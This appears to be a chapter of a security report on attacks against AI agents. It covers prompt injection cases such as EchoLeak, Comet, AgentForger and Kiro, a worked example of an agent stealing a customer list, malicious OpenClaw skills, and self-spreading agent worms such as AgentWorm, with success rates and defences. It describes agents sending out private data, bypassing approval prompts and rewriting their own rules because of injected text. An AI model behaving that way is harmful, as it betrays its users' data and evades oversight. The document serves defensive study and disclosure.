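The recovered computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read the code and the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. Anyone who recovers the detector from a drone that relies on vision can look for patterns that deceive it, with the same complete knowledge of the detector that Woo and Lee gave their attacker. Encrypting the storage would make this harder, but the drone has to decrypt the detector to use it, so the key must be stored on board unless the operator loads it before each flight.

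## Text that an AI agent mistakes for instructions

AI agents are more exposed to misleading text than drones, few of which run software that can read it. An agent regularly reads emails, web pages, calendar invitations and shared documents written by strangers, and any of these may contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the agent will mistake it for instructions. In 2026 researchers demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The best models now resist nearly all attempts in tests, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

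### Why a model can obey the wrong text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for each possible next one:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The developer's standing instructions might be tokens 1 to 800, the user's request 801 to 830, and a stranger's email 831 to 1,200. The model processes all of them in the same calculation. The software inserts markers to show where the request ends and the email begins, and developers train models to ignore instructions in the email. But the markers are tokens too, and although training makes the model less likely to obey the email, nothing in the calculation rules it out.

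Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found an exact cure for it. Suppose a hotel's website looks up a booking by pasting the guest's name into a command:

SELECT room FROM bookings WHERE name = '(whatever the guest typed)'

If the guest types a quotation mark, the database takes it as the end of the name and reads the rest of the guest's text as part of the command. An attacker can use this flaw, known as SQL injection, to read other guests' bookings. To prevent it, the programmer sends the command and the name separately:

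SELECT room FROM bookings WHERE name = ?

The database works out the structure of the command before it puts the name in place of the question mark. It then only compares whatever the guest typed with the stored names, so the programmer doesn't have to guess which names are attacks.

An ordinary language model has no separate input for data that it must never obey. Even if it had one, an agent would often need to follow instructions in the data, whereas a database never has to follow instructions in a field such as a guest's name. For example, a user who asks an agent to register for a conference "as the organiser's email explains" wants it to follow a stranger's instructions for registering but ignore any others.

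Blocking suspicious phrases works poorly because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. *Prompt Injection*, a collection of news reports from The Hacker News, describes how hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot change the figures in a report. After Håkon Måløy reported this, Microsoft blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model. Reworded instructions still worked, and Måløy could reproduce this type of attack on 28 July 2026, 144 days after reporting it.

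Markers also fail when a user pastes someone else's text into a chat, because a supplier's email, for example, then arrives as part of the user's own message. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model resists injections in web pages and tool results better than its predecessor, but resists those in pasted text less well.

### One summary of the morning's mail

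Suppose Nadia runs a small travel agency and has an AI agent summarise her new mail every morning. The agent can search her mailbox, open her files and send email. Overnight, a stranger has emailed her an offer for office chairs. Below the prices, the stranger has added white text on a white background, asking any assistant that reads the message to send the agency's customer list to an outside address.

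1. The software logs in with Nadia's credentials and copies 25 new messages into the context window. The white text goes in with the rest, because a token has no colour.
2. The model should report the hidden request or ignore it. If it treats the request as part of the job, its next output asks the software to open the customer list.
3. The software receives a correctly formed request from its own model. Nadia has the right to open the file, so the software opens it.
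4. The customers' details are now in the context window, and the model asks the software to email them to the stranger.
5. The software sends the email from Nadia's account.
6. The model finishes the summary, which mentions an offer for office chairs.

The attacker stole no password and installed no malware, and every part except the model worked as its designers intended. The logs show Nadia's agent opening her file and sending an email, both of which it does every day. If the software had asked for her approval at step 5, she might have noticed the strange address.

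### The three conditions

Such thefts are possible when an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the theft fails because the attacker cannot give the agent orders, there is no private data to steal, or the agent cannot send the data out.

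The combination is common because access to a mailbox can be enough to create it. Strangers can write to the mailbox, it holds years of private correspondence, and the agent can send messages from it. Breached.company describes the same pattern in IBM Bob, Superhuman AI, Notion AI and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, whose flaws researchers disclosed between 7 and 15 January 2026.

Willison's conditions apply to data theft. An agent that can spend money or delete files can do damage without access to secrets, so exposure to untrusted content is enough to make it dangerous.

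It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is able to send data to outsiders. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was an early attack that used planted instructions against a widely used product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's text led the model to write confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that address out when it tried to load the image.

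Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, and limited the sites from which images could load. Aim Security got past all three defenses. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had affected no customers.

### Calendar invitations and public forms

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can read pages and act on them. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that an attacker could take control of the agent with a malicious calendar invitation. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the attacker could then copy files from the user's computer and steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. A password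 manager may hold the passwords to the user's bank, employer and email accounts, so one attack could expose all of them. Patches fixed part of the problem, but some weaknesses remained under the default settings.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let companies build their own agents, for example to handle customer enquiries. Capsule Security found that an attacker could enter instructions in a public form and get the agent processing it to disclose company data. Public forms are especially easy to exploit because they are meant to collect text from strangers, and the attacker doesn't even need an employee's email address. Microsoft and Salesforce both released patches.

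The evidence of harm in these cases is weak. The Comet entry counts the flaw as an incident with direct harm, but it describes a demonstration by researchers. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* describes the Microsoft and Salesforce flaws as exploited in practice, but it identifies no victim. The claim of exploitation may be based only on Capsule's own tests.

### The attacks of July 2026

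*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the agent never checked whether a click was real, so another browser extension could forge one and start tasks that read the user's email, calendar and most recent Google document. The other extension must already be able to run a script on Claude's website, which narrows the danger considerably (The Hacker News, 2026).

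By default, the user still had to approve the forged task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently. Anthropic had tightened the same entry point in May, after an earlier flaw, by restricting other extensions to the fixed list of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this limited which tasks an extension could request but not who could request them. The gap was still open in mid-July, eight releases later. The attack needs no hidden text, since Anthropic wrote the tasks itself and the agent is mistaken about who requested them.

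Zenity Labs found an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT, called AgentForger, in which a tampered link could create a new agent in the victim's account that took instructions from the attacker every five minutes. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the agent builder ran text from the link without asking the user to confirm it. That text could also change the agent's schedule and approval settings, so the attacker could turn off the check that should have stopped the attack. The agent could access any data the user had connected to ChatGPT and email it out. Requiring confirmation before running text from a link and preventing the model from changing approval settings would address these flaws.

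Researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft described a subtler method called agent data injection. The attacker falsifies a fact the agent relies on, such as the name of an email's sender or the label that identifies a button, rather than giving the agent a new task. In an example from The Hacker News, a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, and one planted review causes the agent to misidentify the "Buy Now" button and press it. No single patch can fix this because it is a class of attack, not a flaw in one product. It also weakens the comparison with databases, because even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still act on false data.

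Another July attack, MemGhost, used a single email to plant a false memory in an agent, a danger that the next section covers.

Disclosures continued through the summer. The table gives four whose repair status was known when they became public.

| Product | Way in | What the attacker could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, Amazon's programming agent | Hidden text on a web page | The developer's computer, by running code on it | Patched |
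| Rovo, Atlassian's office assistant | An uploaded file or a crafted link | Project records and documents open to the user | Confirmed for one route only |
| Microsoft Copilot Personal | A crafted link | Data from connected apps | Patched in August, after a report in December 2025 |
| Grok's web chat | A page the user asks it to summarise | User's name, rough location and prompts in the conversation | None at disclosure |

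The researchers who found the Copilot Personal flaws saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them, and the account of the Grok attack reports no exploitation either. The Grok attack was unreliable, succeeding in 8 of 20 attempts (40%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

The Kiro case shows that attacks can bypass approval prompts. Kiro relied on a developer to click "allow" before it did anything risky, but the hidden text got the agent to rewrite the file that determines which outside tools it starts, without the developer seeing a prompt. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes research presented in August on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome, in which approval prompts also failed to stop every attack. That research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

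### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The rate also depends on whether the attacker adapted to the model, because a fixed list of old attacks makes a model look more secure than it is if its developers have seen similar attacks.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its main outside benchmark, which it developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and that 2.0% of attackers succeeded when given 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The designers chose the attacks in advance because they work in many settings, so the test is not fully adaptive.

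The Decoder reports that in a separate test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. According to the same article, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Newer models have done at least as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report from 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

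Adaptive attackers are a harder test. For programming agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In an older browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

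The 1.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, which gives little indication of how many environments resisted every attempt. If the successes had fallen at random, about 76% of the environments would have had at least one successful attack in 100 attempts. If most of the successes were in a few weak environments, that percentage would be far lower.

Results also vary greatly with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

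These rates are a poor way to rank different companies' models. A VentureBeat comparison shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different kinds of safety documents and have no common injection test.

### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 0.2% rate measured for Opus 5, 100 attempts would give about an 18% chance, and the attacker would need 347 attempts for an even chance.

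Real attempts are not independent, as earlier results for Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from another Gray Swan benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula and with a simple alternative, in which attempts never succeed against 37% of targets and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against the other 63%.

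| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | Some targets immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The alternative fits well, but three measurements are too few to rule out others. It suggests that the formula overstates what an attacker gains by retrying a target that has already resisted many attempts. The attacker does better to look for a weaker target, such as an agent with a different task or an older model.

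An attacker may not be able to make 100 attempts on a stranger's mail agent. That many suspicious emails might attract attention, and the attacker may never learn whether one worked. But the attacker can buy the same product, practise on a private account and send only the version that works. The attacker can also send one message to many agents. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 10,000 agents would yield 20 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

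### What criminals have done so far

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents through the content the agents read. A tool for sale or a hidden instruction on a web page shows that someone has prepared an attack, but not that the attack has worked on any agent.

Businesses already use prompt injection for marketing. The Hacker News describes "Ask AI" buttons on commercial websites that open the visitor's assistant with a question already filled in. Most are harmless, but some also tell the assistant to remember the seller as a trusted source, which could bias its later recommendations. In February 2026, Microsoft identified 31 companies in 14 industries that were doing this, using more than 50 different prompts. The count does not show how many assistants followed these prompts or whether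 anyone bought a worse product as a result.

Confirmed losses are much harder to find. None of the product flaws described above, from EchoLeak in 2025 to the attacks of summer 2026, has a publicly named victim. This is some evidence that criminals still find other methods easier, such as sending people fake login pages. But a theft through an agent could easily go unnoticed, because the agent uses its owner's account and permissions, and the owner sees an ordinary summary. A company that later discovers a leak may never connect it with an email its agent read months before.

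## Malicious add-ons and attacks that spread between agents

An attacker who puts text somewhere an agent reads repeatedly, such as an add-on or a memory file, has many more chances to mislead it than one who sends a malicious email, which the agent usually reads only once. In early 2026 criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons to the public marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Researchers have built worms that copy themselves from one agent to the next, but only in closed tests.

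### Text that an agent loads again and again

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on its owner's computer, where it can run commands, change files and send messages. Owners extend it with skills, each mainly a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, explains that the agent reads these instructions when it needs them and follows them. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, but the model has to follow a skill's instructions for the skill to work.

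The tool descriptions that add-on makers write carry a similar risk. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, warn that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and that attackers can use malicious or altered ones. For instance, a currency converter's description could contain an instruction to include the user's recent messages in every request, though the user would see only a currency converter.

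A single bad entry in an agent's memory can remain after the message that caused it is deleted. Suppose Nadia's agent reads an email on Monday and saves a note that invoices from a certain supplier need no approval. She deletes the email on Tuesday. On Friday an invoice arrives, the software loads the note along with her real preferences, and the agent pays it without asking her. MemGhost, an attack from July, planted a false memory of this kind.

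OpenClaw also keeps its personality and working rules in text files that it loads at the start of every session. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that nothing checks who wrote each line. The model gives these files more weight than skills or memory, but a skill can tell the agent to edit them. If the agent does, it will treat a stranger's text as one of the owner's standing rules.

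Such skills exist outside the laboratory. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one presented as a religion for AI agents. Its installer adds reminders to two of the files that OpenClaw always loads, so deleting the skill may not remove them. The skill's text describes it as benign, but a criminal could use the same method to make an agent run commands without asking.

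### What criminals uploaded

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 bots for a betting site and 28 fake updaters. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped "ClawHub".

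Most of these skills claimed to need a helper program, which was the malware. On Windows it could record what the victim typed. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram chats, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Ordinary antivirus checks were a poor defence because the malicious skills themselves often contained almost no code. VirusTotal gives the example of a fake Yahoo Finance skill that no antivirus engine flagged, although several flagged the program it told users to download. The account that published this skill had published at least 314 malicious skills.

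A few skills needed no separate download. Two worked as advertised but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent out the file where OpenClaw stores its access keys. Anyone with those keys could use the victim's paid AI account and any other service the agent was connected to.

The main campaign used the old trick of persuading someone to install a harmful program, which could work on the owner as well as the agent. OpenClaw added a new marketplace where users expected to follow setup instructions from strangers. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims, and download figures don't help much because the attackers inflated them.

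### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of malicious skills range from 76 to more than a thousand. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the Chinese security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 in a scan of a past copy of ClawHub. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious.

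| Source | Skills examined | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Malicious skills in a larger marketplace |
| Antiy, by 5 February | Not given | At least 1,184 | Malicious skills from twelve accounts |
| *Technical Report* | A past copy of ClawHub | 76 | Highly malicious skills confirmed by hand |
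| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 25,504 (38%) | Skills that the same review called suspicious |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. The marketplace grew quickly, and ClawHub removed or labelled the skills from the early campaigns, so the malicious share was much lower by May. *Technical Report* counted each skill once, even if it had several versions. Its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged, so its count of 76 is a minimum.

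Antiy's count was higher than the one Koi published eleven days later, so growth doesn't explain the difference. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, or counted different versions separately.

"Suspicious" is a much broader label than "malicious". A scanner may flag a skill that manages a mailbox just because it needs access to private messages. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that one scanner marked 36% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious and another marked up to 42%. On another marketplace, all five scanners in the comparison agreed on only 33 of 27,111 skills. It would be misleading to say that a third of all skills are dangerous, or to count only the 0.3%.

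### The screening that followed

ClawHub responded in February by having VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan, check skills and block the malicious ones. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that got through between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, repeated the February campaign's false claim about a required program but used a new server and different malware. Another was padded to exceed the size limit of many scanners. In June, ClawHub added a scanner from NVIDIA.

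The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered advice on banks and brokers but always recommended them through the publisher's referral links, and the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency to help the operator profit from a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues report that of the 206 skills ClawHub's review classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and NVIDIA's scanner only 14. VirusTotal looks mainly for harmful code, while NVIDIA's scanner examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests. It flagged 75% of the suspicious skills.

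In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested the scanners' accuracy by having two security specialists judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills the specialists thought needed a closer look, the best of three scanners flagged an estimated 61% and the worst 22%. These estimates cover a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files were available, and not all of the skills the scanners missed were malicious.

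Human review was even scarcer. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% mentioned powerful abilities such as running commands or using passwords. The most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, so ClawHub could cover that share by checking about 6,500 skills by hand. That would miss newly uploaded malware, and attackers could still inflate their download counts to look popular.

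### What a worm needs

A malicious skill spreads only as fast as people install it, while a worm can keep spreading from infected systems after its author has stopped. To spread widely among AI agents, a worm has to persist after a session ends, carry out the attacker's orders, and pass itself on in a form that works on the next agent. An agent that refuses to do anything harmful can still spread the worm by passing on its text.

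Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an early example called Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store past messages in a database and retrieve relevant ones when writing a reply. Schneier, in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, quotes an account of how it spread:

1. The attacker sends an email containing the worm, and the victim's assistant stores it.
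2. The assistant later retrieves the email while writing to someone else.
3. The email's text makes the model put private data and a copy of the worm into its reply.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle starts again.

In another version, the researchers hid the text in an image. They used GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, but IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that they didn't test the worm on a public email assistant.

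OpenAI found a similar weakness in much newer models. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find flaws in its other models. In June 2026 this attacker produced prompt injections that copied themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a simulated email whose hidden text led an agent to quote the whole message, including the hidden text, in its reply. In another simulation, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

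OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of infected agents. The company now includes self-copying among the attacks it uses to train new models, which should make those models harder to infect.

### AgentWorm

AgentWorm, originally called ClawWorm, is the most thoroughly tested agent worm. Unlike Morris II, it takes lasting control of the agent by adding itself to the rules OpenClaw loads every time it starts. Zhang and colleagues ran it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a closed network.

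They tested three ways for an infected agent to pass the worm on: sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the text directly in a chat. They combined each with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new orders from the attacker. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

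A trial counted as a success only if the new victim saved the worm in its rules, carried out the task after a restart, and then passed the worm on during an ordinary conversation. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
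| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Malicious skills were the most effective attack overall, and their advantage was largest against cautious models. GLM-5 rejected most of the malicious web pages and direct messages but accepted nine in ten of the skills. This may be because a model that rejects a stranger's message can still treat an installed skill as its owner's choice.

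Repeated attempts raised the average success rate from about 46% on the first attempt to 63% after up to three. The rate for Kimi-K2.5 rose from 22% to 40%. It was the model most likely to save the worm and then refuse to carry out the harmful task.

No agent removed the worm after saving it. In a separate test, the worm's text was still present in all 90 infected agents after five restarts, and the harmful task usually ran again.

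Zhang and colleagues also let the worm travel through chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when they used skills and 4.1 when they used web pages, because every agent received the same file. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent had to write out the text again and small changes turned firm orders into vague suggestions.

### Which settings stopped it

Written warnings only partly protected the agents. When Zhang and colleagues added general safety rules of the kind many OpenClaw users share, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 55% across the four models in this test. Rules that told the agent never to change its own settings on a stranger's advice reduced it to 37%. The rules and the worm's instructions were in the same file, and the model often followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

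Two of OpenClaw's built-in controls did better. One restricts which commands the agent can run. The other is a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with its own temporary files, which the software deletes when the session ends.

| Control | Worm saved | Harmful task ran | Worm passed on | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
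| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harmful tasks, but the agents still spread the worm almost as much as before. A later worm whose task needed no forbidden commands could have done damage. The sandbox stopped the whole cycle because the worm could change only a temporary copy of the rules, not the real file.

The sandbox's perfect score applies to worms that need to change those files. A worm that copies itself straight into an email reply, as in OpenAI's simulation, could still spread from a sandboxed agent that can send email. A sandbox can also have flaws, and it makes the agent less useful to people who want it to work on their real files.

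Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw settings files that people had posted on GitHub. None of the 36 personal backups or 14 active deployments used the sandbox or restricted the agent's commands. About 81% of the backups did require a login to reach the agent, so many of their owners had thought about security. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent direct orders, but it doesn't stop the worm, which arrives in messages the agent reads anyway.

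This sample is small, and people who publish their settings may be less careful than others. Judging from the 36 backups alone, the true share using the sandbox could be as high as about 10%. Complaints users posted suggest why the controls were unpopular. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command had approved the program that runs all commands. Turning the sandbox on by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would protect people who never open the settings.

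### Worms that cross between different agents

AgentWorm could also affect people who use agents other than OpenClaw, if attackers adapt it. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design, Hermes's skill scanner blocked every original version. Adapted versions got past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. With the same model, attacks through skills on OpenClaw succeeded 91% of the time.

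Zha and Wang's *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026) describes a worm that made three hops across different agent programs without being adapted for each one. Nobody had to click anything after the first message. The worm used the task lists that some agents check at regular intervals, so the agent would read the planted text again by itself.

Agents often summarise or rephrase what they pass on, which can remove a worm's instructions. This shortened AgentWorm's direct-message chains. Zha and Wang also used language models to search for wording that would still work after such changes. They have withheld the wording and the names of the three programs they tested while the developers work on fixes.

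Zha and Wang's automated search of the programs' code found 31 places where an attacker's text could persist and later reach the model. In 26, the software presents the text as part of the user's request, and models followed it more often when it appeared there than when it appeared in the standing instructions. But Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower", so nobody can yet compare them with AgentWorm's 63%. Their study is good evidence that a worm can spread from one program to another, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

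Zha and Wang's proposed defence focuses on what an agent reads back, because an outsider's text does little harm in a file but can influence the agent once the software loads it into the context window. The defence labels such text, locks the settings files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and removes the agent's risky abilities after it reads outside content. Zha and Wang prove that a worm spreading through files can't complete its cycle if the software enforces these rules. The software would have to keep the label on a sentence even after a model rewrote it, which is harder than labelling a file.

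### How far a worm could spread

Whether a worm dies out or spreads widely depends mainly on how many new agents each infected agent infects. If an infected agent exposes c others before someone cleans it, and each exposure succeeds with probability p, this number is

R₀ = c × p

For example, 10 contacts and a 15% chance of infection give R₀ = 1.5. If R₀ is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the worm dies out. If it is above 1, the worm may keep growing until it runs out of agents to infect.

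A simple formula gives the final share of infected agents, z. Suppose there are N agents, they meet at random, and none can catch the worm twice. Any given agent avoids infection by one particular infected agent with probability 1 − R₀/N. By the end there have been zN infected agents, so the chance of avoiding them all is (1 − R₀/N) raised to the power zN, which is very close to e^(−R₀z) when N is large. This must equal the share that was never infected, 1 − z, so

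z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

For R₀ = 1.5, the solution is z ≈ 0.58, since e^(−1.5 × 0.58) is about 0.42. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, and 58% of 40,000 is about 23,000.

If a share v of the agents is fully protected, each infected agent infects only R₀(1 − v) others. This number falls below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R₀. For R₀ = 1.5, protecting more than a third of the agents is enough to prevent a large outbreak, which also benefits the unprotected agents.

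| R₀ | Final share infected | Out of 40,000 | Share to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 7,000 | More than 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 23,000 | More than 33% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 32,000 | More than 50% |
| 4.2 | 98% | 39,000 | More than 76% |

An outbreak can also end early by luck, because the first few agents may not infect any others. If each infected agent infects a random number of others, averaging 1.5, a worm that starts from one agent has about a 42% chance of dying out early. An attacker who infects five agents at the start reduces that chance to about 1%.

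The highest value in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, who multiplied an assumed five contacts by Minimax's 84% success rate. Their own model is more pessimistic than the simple one because agents can catch the worm again after their owners clean them. In that model, about 95–97% of agents end up infected at any one time if owners clean 5% of the infected agents in each round of contacts, and 37–58% even if they clean half.

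### Why laboratory rates exaggerate the danger

AgentWorm's 63% is the chance of infection when a vulnerable agent with default settings reads the worm in a quiet chat and the sender can try again. Outside the laboratory, p would be lower because many contacts are people, or agents that run other software or never see the message. If one contact in five is a vulnerable agent that reads the message, five contacts give R₀ = 5 × 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.63. A worm that started from one agent would then infect fewer than three agents on average, including the first.

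The number of contacts is even less certain, and the figure of five is an assumption. A personal agent that talks only to its owner has no contacts, while an agent in busy group chats may have hundreds. The simple model leaves out this variation, although a few very well-connected agents can keep a worm spreading when the average agent would not.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. All five models in the AgentWorm tests date from early 2026 or before, and some newer ones resist injected text far better. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single injection attempts worked. At that rate, each infected agent would need more than 500 contacts to keep a worm spreading. A worm written for that model might succeed more often, and many owners will keep using cheaper or older models.

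People and platforms can also slow a worm. Zhang and colleagues write that someone in the chat might notice a strange request to change an agent's settings, and that some platforms shorten or filter messages. ClawHub could stop the most successful route in their tests by deleting one skill, although this wouldn't clean the agents that had already installed it. Blocking a worm sent by direct message is harder because each agent may word it differently.

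Agents can read and answer messages at night, so an outbreak could pass through several generations of infection before anyone is awake to notice. AgentWorm could also fetch new instructions from the attacker, so an infection that looks harmless could become destructive later.

### Robots that could infect other robots

Attacks can also spread between physical machines. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up its Wi-Fi. The infected robot could then look for others nearby and infect them automatically.

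UniPwn worked because the robots accepted commands they should have rejected, much like a drone with an unprotected radio link. It involves no language model or misleading text. Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so the attack's spread would depend on how many robots are close together. An infected robot might reach dozens of others in a warehouse or at a trade fair, but none in a house where it is the only robot. No outbreak among Unitree robots is publicly known.

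### Whether any agent worm has spread

No AI agent worm is publicly known to have spread in the wild. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen its self-copying injections only in training, not in real incidents. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak, because a worm has to leave copies of itself in other people's chats and inboxes, where someone is likely to notice. A small outbreak could more easily go unnoticed.

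The closest real case to a worm that spreads between AI agents is wake-up, a ClawHub skill described as a shared consciousness for agents. VirusTotal found that the skill instructs agents to recruit others, records which agent referred each recruit, and has every agent check a server every four hours. It looks like an art project or a social experiment. It has most of the parts of a worm, but there is no evidence that it spread by itself.

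Some recent warnings concern a different kind of worm, a program that uses AI to break into ordinary computers. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* on a research prototype that learns as it spreads. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* that Anthropic had warned that AI worms able to take over home networks may be only months away. Such worms could attack people who don't use AI agents, so a sandbox around an agent would do little to stop them.

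## How one flaw can affect millions of people

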